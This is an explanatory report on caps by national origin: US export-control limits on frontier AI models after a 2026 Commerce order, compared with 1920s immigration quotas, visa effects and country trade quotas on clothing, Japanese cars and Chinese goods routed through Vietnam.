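# Limiting access to frontier AI by national origin: how caps are designed and how they are evaded

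## What is capped and how an origin is assigned

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to cut off every foreign national from its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers, including Americans.

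Governments and AI companies now limit who may use frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and who may buy the chips that run them. Many of these limits depend on national origin, meaning the country that a rule assigns to a user, company or model. Some are caps, which set a fixed maximum quantity for a country, company or person. A ban is a cap of zero. Others are preference systems, which rank applicants so that some people or countries get in first or without any limit. A tier is a group of countries that a rule treats alike. Immigration and trade officials used all of these devices long before AI models existed.

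### Chips, rented computing and models

A government that wants to keep AI capability away from a country can limit chips, rented computing power, or the model itself. Chips are the easiest to restrict because they are physical objects that have to be shipped, and inspectors can visit the buildings where they are supposed to be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses, can already count chips by their total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a TPP of about 15,800. A rule can therefore cap the total TPP a country may receive, and officials can check that total against shipping records.

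Rented computing does not pass through customs. The customer uses chips in somebody else's data centre and receives none of the underlying hardware, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The chips stay where the exporter said they would go, even as the customers change. The operator may also know little about those customers. In 2008 a company told the Bureau of Industry and Security that the provider cannot see the programs its customers run, according to the bureau's reply (2009).

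A model can be transferred by copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the developer's involvement, given enough computers. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so no access control applies to it.

The other form is API access, in which the user sends requests over the internet and the weights stay on the provider's computers. The developer can shut down the whole service within hours, as Anthropic did, but excluding only some users is much harder. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the June order, points out that access is controlled through a registration form, an email address and an internet address. The form does not ask for nationality, commercial software can disguise a user's location,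 and an American can pass the answers on to anybody. Many businesses also build the model into internal tools and automated agents, and a legal commentary on Mondaq notes that a foreign employee may then use the model without logging in to it. A developer can also train another model on the answers to copy part of the original model's ability, a technique called distillation.

### Four tests of origin

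US export law applies a **nationality** test through the term "foreign person". The University of Pittsburgh's guidance for staff says the term covers anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident (a "green card" holder) or a protected individual such as a refugee, as well as any company not organised under US law. The regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so someone born in Iran who later became Canadian counts as Canadian.

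**Location.** A rule can depend on where the user is, regardless of nationality. In its 2009 reply, the Bureau of Industry and Security interpreted a restriction on helping foreign missile programmes this way. A computing provider that knows of a customer's missile work must consider the customer's location but need not ask about nationality, because the restriction covers activities in or by the listed countries and doesn't cover their nationals who live elsewhere.

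**Headquarters or ultimate parent.** According to WilmerHale, US chip controls already restrict exports to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, including China). The test covers subsidiaries wherever they are located, so sellers must find out who owns the buyer, sometimes through several layers of ownership.

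An origin test can be based on the country of the model's developer rather than the user's. *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, would set requirements for contractors' use of "American AI systems".

The tests can produce different results for the same person. For example, a Canadian engineer might work in California on a temporary visa for a Singapore firm with a Chinese parent company, and use a US model over an API.

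| Test | Fact that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Canadian citizen | Out, if the rule bars all foreign nationals; in, if it bars only Chinese nationals |
| Location | California | In |
| Headquarters or ultimate parent | Singapore firm, Chinese parent | In, if the rule stops at her employer; out, if it goes up to the ultimate parent |
| Developer's country | United States | In, if the rule favours American models |

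Small changes in her circumstances reverse these results. If she gets a green card, the nationality test no longer applies to her, since permanent residents are exempt according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* page. Her employer may still be a foreign person, in which case a provider that contracts with the firm still has a foreign person as its customer. If she moves to an American start-up, her nationality still matters but the Chinese parent no longer does. If she works from the Singapore office for a month, only the location test is affected. None of the four tests depends on what she does with the model.

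To assign an origin, a provider has the user's internet address, which gives a rough location, and may have a company name. It usually doesn't have the user's passport or a chart of who owns the company.

### Exports, licences and letters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export is ordinarily a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. Under the regulations, a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts as an export to that person's own country, called a deemed export. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release as an inspection that reveals the technology or source code to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of it.

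The law therefore treats using a thing differently from learning how it works. As the University of Pittsburgh interprets the rules, a foreign researcher on an American campus may operate a controlled machine without an export licence, but the university may need one before showing that researcher the technology behind it. Much of the argument about AI models is over whether chatting with a model is more like operating the machine or being shown the technology.

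A licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a transaction. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, the destination, the end use and the end user. Companies normally work this out from published rules and lists. BIS can also send an individual company an is-informed letter, telling it that it needs a licence for named items. According to BIS's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024), each letter sets out what it covers, how BIS will judge applications and how to apply, and a company that ignores it faces the same penalties as for breaking any other licence requirement.

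Is-informed letters appeal to the government because they are fast. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that they take effect at once, without the public notice and comment that come with ordinary rulemaking. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, and often followed them with public restrictions. Those letters concerned particular customers in China, so one about every foreign national in the world was new.

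### Whether remote use is an export

A control on model weights fits export control law fairly well, because the weights are the technology itself and sending them abroad transmits it. But ordinary API users never receive the weights, so a limit on those users needs another legal basis. For years, BIS had told cloud companies that remote use was not an export.

The 2009 reply was the first of three advisory opinions. BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity ships no commodity, software or technology to the user, so the service falls outside the EAR and the provider need not ask about the customer's nationality. However, the provider does make an export if it sends the customer controlled software or manuals that are not public. A separate rule still forbids unlicensed services that the provider knows will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

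The second opinion, "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", dealt with the cloud provider's own staff. It appears under 11 January 2011 in an archived list from the Bureau of Industry and Security. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), a cloud provider needs no deemed-export licence for the foreign nationals who administer its systems.

The third opinion covers the case closest to an AI model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) considers online stores where the customer runs a program on the store's computers and never downloads it. The agency found no export of software, and therefore no basis for requiring a licence even when foreign government users ran certain restricted encryption software on a server in the United States. DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing that December, thought the opinion completed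 the guidance on how such companies could legally serve customers abroad. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), all three opinions were still on the agency's website in June 2026, and the industry relied on them widely.

The 2009 and 2014 letters offer weaker protection than that reliance suggests. The 2009 letter covered storage and running set programs on the customer's own data, and it warns that different facts may bring different obligations. The 2014 letter acknowledges that "there may be export of technology" even where no software is transferred. Neither letter addressed a service that writes new technical text on request, as a frontier model does.

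The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says Commerce will probably argue that access to a model amounts to release because a foreign laboratory can copy the model's abilities by questioning it at length, a technique called distillation. The essay replies that BIS itself said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. It also points out that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a conversation with a model a release.

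Rozenshtein's argument is based on the model's answers. The EAR defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a model's reply to a request for attack software might itself be technology, and the user clearly receives it. This seems the better of the two arguments, but it would justify controlling only dangerous answers, which most requests don't call for. Rozenshtein notes that to justify a ban on all foreign use this way, Commerce would have to show that the developer's filters cannot block the dangerous answers.

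Congress has been working on the gap since before the June order. POPVOX's *H.R. 8152 Remote Access Security Act* (2024), a bill-tracking page, shows a first version from April 2024 that got as far as the Senate banking committee. The House passed a new version on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the reason was concern that Chinese companies were getting around the chip controls by using offshore data centres.

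Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS license and punish "remote access", as it already can exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access, over a network and from a different location, to an item under US export jurisdiction, where the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It therefore applies both a nationality test and a location test, and our engineer would fall under it if the server were in Oregon. The text isn't limited to chips, but it would cover an API only if the model behind the API is an item under the Act, a claim Mayer Brown also calls novel.

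Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read the bill as a sign that BIS lacked the power already. That reading is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about existing powers. By mid-November 2026 the bill had not become law, and BIS had issued an interim rule on rented computing without it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were trying to put a ban on Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips into the annual defence bill. Commerce later withdrew the June order on the ground that BIS had reassessed the risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, but that explanation does not resolve the legal question.

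### Diversion, relocation and substitution

Even a legally sound limit may not keep out everyone it blocks, because the people it blocks look for another way to get access. In diversion, the capped item reaches an excluded party through someone who is allowed to have it. BIS uses the word for goods that reach Russia through third countries, and an American who forwards a model's answers to a barred colleague is a small-scale example. In relocation, the excluded party changes its country, on paper or in fact, so that the rule no longer applies, for instance by moving its headquarters.

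Substitution means getting a similar product from another supplier. On the day of the June order, Anthropic claimed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could match the ability that had worried the government. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but members of Congress also asked the Commerce Secretary, in their letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same or similar capability.

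A simple piece of accounting puts the three together:

**net denial = B × (1 − d − r − q·s)**

B is the flow that the rule initially blocks, measured in whatever unit suits the case, such as chips, visas or user accounts. A share d of B returns by diversion, r by relocation and s by substitution. The substitute's quality, q, ranges from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as the original). Diverted and relocated access counts in full because the excluded party gets the original.

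Suppose B = 100, d = 0.2, r = 0.1, s = 0.5 and q = 0.8. Diversion returns 20 units and relocation returns 10. Substitutes replace another 50, but at four-fifths of the quality, so they count as 40. The net denial is 30 units, made up of 20 that nobody recovers and 10 lost to lower quality.

The formula is an illustrative identity, not an estimate, and these numbers are invented. It also doesn't account for whom the rule was meant to stop. On 12 June the blocked flow included every American customer of the two models, and B would include their loss unless the analyst removed it.

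The shares also shift when a government tightens controls on one of them. Suppose better enforcement halves diversion, from 0.2 to 0.1, and everyone it stops turns to the substitute, so that s rises to 0.6. Enforcement has cut off ten more units of the restricted product, but net denial rises by only two, from 30 to 32, because the substitute is nearly as good.

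## National-origin immigration quotas and where migrants went

The United States capped immigration by country of birth from 1921 and kept the caps for more than four decades. Researchers have since studied the caps using census returns, scientists' careers and border records, which makes this the best-documented case of a cap by national origin.

### Three formulas

Before 1921, European immigrants faced few restrictions, and close to a million people arrived each year, according to *The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets* (Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues, 2021). The Emergency Quota Act of 1921 set each nationality's yearly quota at 3 per cent of its immigrants living in the United States at the 1910 census. The quotas for Europe totalled about 360,000. The Immigration Act of 1924 cut the rate to 2 per cent and based it on the 1890 census, taken before most southern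 and eastern Europeans had arrived.

A third formula took effect in July 1929. It divided about 150,000 places in proportion to the estimated national origins of the white population in 1920, with a minimum of 100 for each country. Officials had to estimate where the ancestors of tens of millions of people had come from. The record of a 1929 Senate hearing, *National origins provision of immigration law*, shows that they derived part of each quota from the population of 1790, the "original native stock", and part from later immigrants. President Hoover (1929) said in *The President's News Conference* that he had opposed this basis but that the law obliged him to proclaim the new quotas.

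Italy's quota fell from 42,057 under the 1921 Act (*Immigration Act 1924*, a French university's course page) to 3,845 under the 1924 Act (History Matters, a teaching site). *Proclamation 1872*, as reproduced by the American Presidency Project, lists Italy's 1929 quota as 5,802. Dividing each of the first two quotas by its percentage rate gives the census population it was based on. Those populations can be used to calculate what Italy's quota would have been if Congress had changed only the rate or only the census.

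| Rule | Base | Italy's yearly quota |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 Act: 3% | 1910 census, about 1.4 million Italians | 42,057 |
| Hypothetical: 2% | 1910 census | about 28,000 |
| Hypothetical: 3% | 1890 census, about 192,000 Italians | about 5,800 |
| 1924 Act: 2% | 1890 census | 3,845 |
| 1929 formula: share of about 150,000 | Estimated origins of the 1920 population | 5,802 |

The lower rate alone would have cut Italy's quota by a third and the earlier census alone by 86 per cent, so the choice of base year accounted for most of the reduction. Countries whose emigrants had mostly left before 1890 lost much less. According to *Immigration Act 1924*, the change reduced the quotas of north-western Europe by 29 per cent and those of southern and eastern Europe by 87 per cent.

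The 1929 formula mainly redistributed places within north-western Europe. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *National Origins Quotas to Become Effective July First* reports that the quota for Great Britain and Northern Ireland rose from 34,007 to 65,721, while the Irish Free State's fell from 28,567 to 17,853 and Norway's from 6,453 to 2,377. Romania lost more than half of its 630 places, but the quotas of Italy, Greece and Hungary rose, so Abramitzky and colleagues' description of the formula as a further restriction on southern and eastern Europe does not hold for every country there.

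### Birth, family and country ceilings

The quotas assigned people to countries by place of birth. *Proclamation 1703* (American Presidency Project copy), which set the quotas for 1924–25, opened each minimum quota only to people who were born in the country it covered and were eligible for US citizenship. It charged people born in certain European colonies to the ruling power's quota. The citizenship requirement mattered in Asia. China and India each had a quota of 100 in 1929, but Massey and Pren (2012) note in *Unintended Consequences of US Immigration Policy* that other laws already barred nearly all Asian immigration.

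Under export law, by contrast, a person's origin changes when they gain a new citizenship or permanent residence. A test based on birthplace is harsh on people who left a country as infants, but it almost eliminates relocation as a way around a cap, because nobody can change where they were born.

The present law still counts immigrants by country of birth, with a few exceptions. The best known lets a husband or wife use the other spouse's country if that keeps the couple from being separated. Someone born in a country with a long queue can therefore wait years less if their spouse was born in a country without one.

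The Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952 kept the national quotas but added a preference system within them, which ranked people with needed skills first and then certain relatives of citizens and residents. Congress repealed the quotas in 1965, though they stayed in effect until June 1968, according to the Center for Immigration Studies' *The Rise and Fall of the Immigration Act of 1924*. The preference system that replaced them ranked applicants by family ties and labour market needs, regardless of their country.

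The 1965 Act also put the first numerical cap on immigration from the Western Hemisphere, at 120,000 a year. According to Massey and Pren, Congress limited each country in the hemisphere to 20,000 visas a year in 1976. In 1978 it merged the hemispheric caps into a worldwide ceiling of 290,000, which it lowered to 270,000 in 1980. None of these limits applied to spouses, parents and children of US citizens. Today people born in any one country may receive at most 7 per cent of the capped visas each year. Because this ceiling is the same whatever a country's population, the longest queues are for people from populous countries with many applicants.

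### What the 1920s quotas stopped and what they redirected

The quotas kept out most of the people Congress wanted to exclude. *Immigration and Innovation* (Moser, Parsa and San, 2025) reports that under the 1924 Act, Italian arrivals fell by more than 90 per cent, while arrivals from Britain and Ireland fell by 19 per cent. Abramitzky and colleagues count nearly six million southern and eastern Europeans entering between 1902 and 1910, and fewer than a million after the quotas. These Europeans' share of all immigration fell from 70 per cent in the 1910s to 15 per cent after 1924.

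Arrivals from the Western Hemisphere quadrupled between the 1900s and the 1920s. Congress had exempted the hemisphere from the quotas because it did not want to offend neighbouring countries and because employers needed workers, especially Mexicans, according to *Immigration Act 1924*. Around 500,000 Mexicans came between 1920 and 1930. Even if all of them came because of the quotas, they would offset only about a tenth of the fall in southern and eastern European arrivals. Including Canadians and Caribbean islanders would raise that fraction.

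To find out whether these newcomers really replaced the missing Europeans, Abramitzky and colleagues compared 460 local labour markets. Suppose two areas had the same share of immigrants in 1900, but one had attracted Italians and the other Germans. After 1924 the Italian area should lose most of its new arrivals and the German area hardly any. The authors scored each area's exposure to the quotas as follows:

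**exposure = sum over countries of (share of the area's population born in the country) × (share of that country's expected migration that the quota blocked)**

The blocked share averages 0.925 for southern and eastern Europe and 0.07 for north-western Europe, and it is zero for exempt countries. The study follows the areas through the censuses of 1900, 1910 and 1930. It also repeats the comparison as if the border had closed around 1900, when a literacy test nearly became law, and finds no decline in immigration to the exposed areas. This suggests that those areas weren't already losing immigrants for some other reason.

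In cities, a loss of 1.5 recent European immigrants per 100 residents was associated with a gain of 2.6 other newcomers per 100. About a quarter of the newcomers came from Canada, Mexico and the Caribbean. That is 0.65 per 100 residents, enough to replace roughly two-fifths of the lost Europeans. Most of the others were Americans moving from elsewhere in the country. These estimates measure differences between places, so they don't add up to a national total. They also depend on where the city boundary is drawn. An earlier study by Tabellini covered only central cities and found no such inflow, while Abramitzky and colleagues found much of it in the suburbs.

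A factory owner in Chicago could replace one group of workers with another, but the Italians themselves did not enter through Mexico. The quota kept Italians out but was less effective at limiting total immigration.

Some of the excluded Europeans went elsewhere. *The U.S. Italian Community and the Immigration Act of 1924*, an article in the community newspaper La Gazzetta Italiana, mentions opponents of Mussolini who settled in Argentina. But Abramitzky and colleagues point out that Argentina and Canada were also moving away from open immigration in these years, so the alternatives were shrinking.

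The quotas had less effect on immigration from the countries Congress preferred. North-western European countries rarely filled their quotas, because the US government could not make people take the places it offered. *What Did 1924's National Origins Quotas Really Accomplish?* (Fishman, 2025) concludes that the 1924 Act did not increase the north-western share of America's European immigrant population, although Fishman approves of the Act and writes for a think tank that favours lower immigration.

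### Scientists, whom the quotas mostly exempted

Congress meant the quotas to keep out unskilled workers. Professors with at least two years in the job and students coming to an accredited institution could enter outside the quotas, but scientists who worked in industry were subject to them.

Moser and colleagues used a 1956 directory of 82,094 American scientists to determine when those born in Europe had arrived. Before 1924, similar numbers came from southern and eastern Europe and from the rest of the continent. After that, far fewer came from southern and eastern Europe than from the rest. Moser and colleagues estimate that if the earlier ratio had held, American science would have had 1,164 more southern and eastern European scientists by 1956. The missing scientists include about 670 who would have come as students and 122 as professors, all of them exempt from the quotas. Moser and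 colleagues suggest that by declaring some nationalities unwanted, the law discouraged even the people it still admitted.

The figure of 1,164 depends on the assumption that the ratio would have stayed the same for three decades. It would probably have changed even without quotas, because those decades include the Nazi persecution, which drove many German-speaking scientists to the United States, and the murder of most of Poland's Jews. Still, the loss was too large and came too suddenly after 1924 for the war alone to explain it.

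A few of the missing scientists went to Palestine. Among scientists born in southern and eastern Europe and listed in a 1955 register of Jewish scientists, an average of 1.4 a year moved there in the 1910s and 8.8 a year between 1920 and 1925. In 1925 alone, 15 went to Palestine and one to the United States. But from 1926 to 1950 the average was only 2.3 a year, or fewer than 60 people in all. These moves made up for a small part of the loss, and some of these scientists would have chosen Palestine anyway.

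The quotas also affected scientists who were already in America. Moser and colleagues compared patenting in 332 research fields in which southern and eastern Europeans had been active with 314 fields in which they had not. After 1924, American scientists patented about 30 per cent less in the first group, relative to the second. The absent immigrants would have filed only 6 per cent of the missing patents themselves. US-born scientists would have produced most of them, and Moser and colleagues attribute this loss partly to reduced collaboration. Scientists in Canada, which had no such quotas, showed no comparable decline in the same fields, so a general slowdown in those fields is an unlikely explanation.

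Davison, Doran and Yoon (2025) reach a similar conclusion about ordinary workers. They find that growing labour scarcity in this period discouraged invention, partly because inventions paid off best where production employed many people.

### Mexico after 1965

The cap on the Western Hemisphere took effect in 1968, the same year the Bracero programme finished winding down. Since 1942 the programme had admitted Mexicans for short-term work, and most went home afterwards. Congress voted in 1964 to end it. In the late 1950s Mexicans received around 450,000 temporary work permits and 50,000 permanent visas a year. By the late 1970s the temporary permits were gone and Mexico's ceiling was 20,000 permanent visas a year.

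Massey and Pren estimate unauthorised entry from the number of arrests per thousand Border Patrol agents, so that a larger patrol does not by itself look like a larger flow. Their measure rose from about 40,000 in 1965 to about 460,000 in 1977 and then levelled off. They claim only that it shows the trend, not that it counts actual entries. The employers, jobs and family contacts were still there, and the workers kept coming without papers.

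The cap probably played the smaller part in this episode, which people often cite as an example of a cap that backfired. Of the 480,000 yearly places that Mexicans lost, about 94 per cent were Bracero permits. The 20,000 ceiling came in 1976, only a year before arrests peaked, so it cannot explain the earlier rise. Massey and Pren attribute the increase "almost entirely" to the end of the Bracero programme. The caps kept permanent visas from absorbing the displaced workers. Hatton (2015), in *United States Immigration Policy*, also attributes part of the wider growth in immigration after 1965 to legislation that predated the Act.

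Legal immigration grew as well, through the exemption for relatives. The ceiling of 20,000 a year would have limited Mexican immigration to 200,000 a decade, but a million Mexicans came legally in the 1980s and 2.8 million in the 1990s. Massey and Pren attribute this to laws Congress passed from 1986 onward, which reduced the rights of permanent residents and made them easier to deport. This gave them a reason to become citizens, and as citizens they could bring in spouses, parents and children outside the ceiling.

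The Border Patrol's budget grew by a factor of 6.5 between 1977 and 1995. As enforcement tightened, crossing became more expensive and dangerous, so people who had got in stopped going home between jobs. The number of Mexicans living in the country without authorisation rose from 1.13 million in 1980 to 7.03 million in 2008. According to Massey and Pren, the growth sped up in the 1990s because fewer people left, while the number coming in had hardly changed.

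### Visas and return migration

One country's border with one neighbour could be a special case. Czaika and de Haas (2017) looked for the same pattern more widely in *The Effect of Visas on Migration Processes*, using yearly migration between 38 destination countries and about 190 countries of origin from 1973 to 2012. During that time, the destinations introduced travel visa requirements for 547 pairs of countries and dropped them for 612. Travel visas are for short visits, but governments also use them to keep out people who might stay.

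In a simple comparison, visa requirements were associated with 27 per cent lower entries and 17 per cent lower departures. This may understate the effect, because governments tend to impose visas on countries that already send many people. To correct for this, Czaika and de Haas predicted visa requirements from how similarly two countries vote in the United Nations General Assembly. After the correction, entries were 67 per cent lower and departures 88 per cent lower, but net immigration was only 38 per cent lower.

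The correction is valid only if similar voting affects migration through visas alone, which is doubtful because friendly governments make moving easier in many other ways. Without the correction, net immigration falls by 26 per cent, almost exactly as much as entry, so the drop in departures barely offsets the restriction. Visas reduce return in both sets of estimates, but only the larger, less certain corrected estimates support the claim that this undoes much of a visa's effect. The net-denial formula counts only the blocked flow and has no term for people who stay longer because of the restriction.

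Entries fell only gradually after a government introduced a visa requirement, because migrants already in the country helped others to follow by family routes or illegally. Entries rose almost at once when a government removed the requirement, and Czaika and de Haas suggest that people hurried in case it came back.

A visa requirement can also divert migrants to another country. Bertoli and Fernández-Huertas Moraga (2018) report that visa policies have very large effects, which extend to migration to third countries. A government that measures only its own arrivals will count these migrants' absence as a success, even though they moved elsewhere.

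### What made redirection large

Redirection was greatest where a neighboring country was exempt from the quotas. In the 1920s American employers recruited in Mexico, and Abramitzky and colleagues cite histories of Mexicans replacing Russian Germans in the sugar-beet fields and Europeans in Chicago's factories. Although Mexicans were exempt from the quotas, from 1921 they had to pay a ten-dollar visa fee and undergo a humiliating medical inspection at the official crossings, and many crossed elsewhere. Italians could not do the same without first crossing an ocean. Czaika and de Haas make a similar point about modern visas, which seem to work best against distant countries whose people can come only by air, because airlines refuse passengers without papers.

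Migration resumed after an abrupt cut mainly where migrants still had an open route. Italy's quota fell by nine-tenths in a single step in 1924, and Italian arrivals fell with it. The Bracero programme shrank to nothing between 1965 and 1968, but the land border, experienced migrants and willing employers remained, and the flow resumed within about a decade. A slower reduction might have given farms time to change how they worked, but no country in these studies tried one on a comparable scale.

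Whether other workers replaced the lost immigrants after 1924 depended on demand for labour. City employers still wanted workers, and replacements arrived. Farmers who lost immigrant labour bought machinery and switched to crops that needed fewer hands, so no replacements came. No available machines could do the work in mines, and mining shrank in the areas most exposed to the quotas.

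## Trade quotas by country and where goods went

Manufacturers can change where their goods come from by moving a factory, or they can claim to have moved it, whereas migrants cannot change their birthplace.

### Quota rents and rules of origin

A trade quota by country limits how many units of a product one country may sell to another in a year. If buyers want more, the price rises. Suppose a Chinese factory can make and ship a shirt for $5, but the shirt sells for $8 in the United States because of a quota. The extra $3, called the quota rent, goes to whoever holds the right to ship. A government that auctions import licences keeps the rent. If the exporting country's government gives the rights to its own firms, as was usual for clothing, foreign buyers pay the rent to those firms. A $3 tariff would raise the price by the same amount, but the importing country's treasury would collect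 the money.

These rents can be large. Boorstein and Feenstra found that a restraint on American steel imports from 1969 to 1974 cost the United States more in rents than in lost efficiency.

Anyone who can bring in the same shirt under another country's name can also profit from the rent. Customs officials try to prevent this with rules of origin, which set how much work a country must do on a product before it counts as that country's own. The general American test is "substantial transformation", which roughly means that the work must turn the imported materials into a different article. Trade agreements often add more specific conditions, such as requiring a garment's fabric to come from a member country.

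A firm that wants a new country of origin for its goods can change the label and the paperwork, or it can move production. A middle option is to use a factory in the new country for only the cheapest work that qualifies under the rule.

### Chinese clothes and African factories

From 1974, the Multi-Fibre Arrangement let importing countries set separate textile and clothing quotas for each exporting country. A successor agreement continued the quotas from 1995 until the end of 2004. A manufacturer whose home country had used up its quota could gain by producing in a country that had quota left or had no quota.

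A US law, the African Growth and Opportunity Act, made parts of Africa especially attractive from late 2000. It let clothing from qualifying African countries enter the US free of duty and quota. The poorer countries could use fabric from anywhere if they assembled the garment themselves. South Africa and, for most of the period, Mauritius had to follow rules about where the fabric came from.

Asian clothing firms moved in quickly. *The rise and fall of (Chinese) African apparel exports* (Rotunno, Vézina and Wang, 2013) cites research showing that 80 per cent of the 34 garment plants in Kenya's export zone had Asian owners. Local components made up only 3 per cent of the sales value of Kenya's clothing exports.

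Rotunno and his co-authors tested whether Chinese clothes were passing through these countries by comparing China's exports to each African country with that country's exports to the United States, in each category of clothing, from 1996 to 2008. The two might rise together by coincidence, so they checked whether the link depended on firms having a reason to reroute. Chinese exports predicted African exports only where the African country was free of fabric rules and China faced an American quota on that category. The link grew stronger as China came closer to filling the quota. Clothing exports from other large producers, such as India, Italy and Turkey, showed no such pattern.

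Direct transhipment, in which Chinese clothes pass through Africa with little further work, may have accounted for around 22 per cent of Africa's clothing exports between 2001 and 2008, according to the published estimate. An earlier draft put the share at around half, so the size of the rerouting is much less certain than its existence.

The study also calculates how much textile material the African factories would have needed, finds that China sent far less, and infers that the clothes arrived nearly finished. This is the weakest part of the study, because the calculation assumes that African factories use materials in the same proportions as American ones. Surveys cited in the study also found that Kenyan factories got fabric from parent companies in Pakistan, Taiwan and Sri Lanka, which could account for some of the missing material.

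The European Union kept its rules about fabric, and its clothing imports from the same African countries did not rise sharply in 2001 as American imports did. Much of the American trade was probably legal. Congress had required only assembly, so firms had no reason to move other stages of production to Africa. A factory in Lesotho that sewed together Chinese pieces met the American rule, while one that forwarded finished shirts under a false certificate broke it. Trade statistics don't show which of the two happened.

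When the quotas ended in 2005, China's exports surged and Africa's fell. The United States negotiated limits on some Chinese clothing that lasted until 2008, and African clothes still entered duty-free, but many of the factories left Africa anyway. The factories had provided jobs while they were there, which was one purpose of the African preference.

### Japanese cars

Japanese cars tripled their American sales between 1970 and 1976, to more than a million a year, according to American Compass' *The cap on cars from Japan, the rescue of Detroit*. On 1 May 1981, Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States (Feenstra, 1984, *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980-81*). The exporting country enforces this kind of "voluntary" quota on its own firms, so Japanese carmakers could keep the rent, the extra profit from higher prices when supply is limited.

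The limit applied to the number of cars, regardless of price. If the shortage adds $1,000 to the price of every imported car, a $5,000 car costs 20 per cent more but a $10,000 car only 10 per cent more, which makes the expensive model a relatively better buy. The carmaker also has a strong incentive to earn more on each car because it can't sell more of them. A 25 per cent tariff would raise both prices in the same proportion, so it wouldn't change their relative prices.

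Small Japanese trucks faced a tariff of exactly that size from August 1980. Feenstra (1988), in *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos*, compared these trucks with Japanese cars from 1979 to 1985 and found substantial upgrading in cars but no clear change in trucks. Truck buyers may care less about extras, but the comparison still makes it harder to attribute the change in cars to a general taste for better-equipped Japanese vehicles.

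Feenstra estimates that the quota cost the United States more than $1,000 for each car imported in 1983 and 1984. Part of that loss came from features that buyers would not otherwise have chosen. *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change* estimates that between a quarter and a third of the value of the upgrading was wasted this way.

The same thing happened with other quotas. Boorstein and Feenstra found that the quality of American steel imports rose by 7.4 per cent under the earlier restraint, mostly in its first year. Britain, France and Germany also negotiated limits on Japanese cars, and *Price, Quality and Welfare Effects of European VERs on Japanese Autos* finds upgrading in the French and German markets between 1981 and 1983. A cap on the number of AI chips would give buyers a similar reason to choose the most powerful ones, but a cap on total processing performance would not,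 because a chip twice as powerful would use up twice as much of the allowance.

Japanese companies also built cars at factories in the United States, known as transplants, where the export limit did not apply. *U.S. Strategic Trade Policy and Japanese Automobiles* (Kim 1996) examines these factories alongside the limit. American Compass, a think tank that defends the limit, credits it with rescuing Detroit and starting a car industry in the American South. On this view, the limit's main benefit was that carmakers got around it by building factories in the United States, which the country wanted.

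That defence is reasonable, but it depends on the cap having caused the factories to be built. Honda announced its Ohio car plant in 1980, before the restraint began, though carmakers could already see that a limit might be coming. A cap also doesn't reliably protect the existing industry. In the three European countries, local carmakers kept losing ground after the limits took effect.

### Vietnam and the tariffs on China

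Like caps, the tariffs that the United States has placed on Chinese goods since 2018 depend on origin, so they also give exporters a reason to change it. According to *Just passing through?* (Zou and Gong, 2026), the average tariff on the products covered rose from 2.6 per cent in 2017 to 21 per cent by September 2019. Vietnam, which borders China, paid little or nothing on most manufactured goods. Its yearly exports to the United States grew from $49.1 billion in 2018 to $101.9 billion in 2021.

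Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues, in *Exports in Disguise?*, used records of individual shipments to estimate how much of this growth consisted of Chinese goods passing through. They sorted the shipments into narrow product categories, each with an eight-digit customs code, and applied this rule to each category in every quarter:

**rerouted value = the smaller of (imports from China) and (exports to the United States)**

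If a province imports $3 million of one type of lamp from China and exports $5 million of the same lamp to America, the rule counts $3 million as rerouted. The estimate depends heavily on whether one matches imports to exports across the whole country, within a province or within a single firm.

| Where the match must occur | Rerouted share of exports to the US, 2018 | Share in 2021 | Share of 2018–2021 growth |
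|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in Vietnam | 15.1% | 18.2% | 21.1% |
| Same province | 5.8% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
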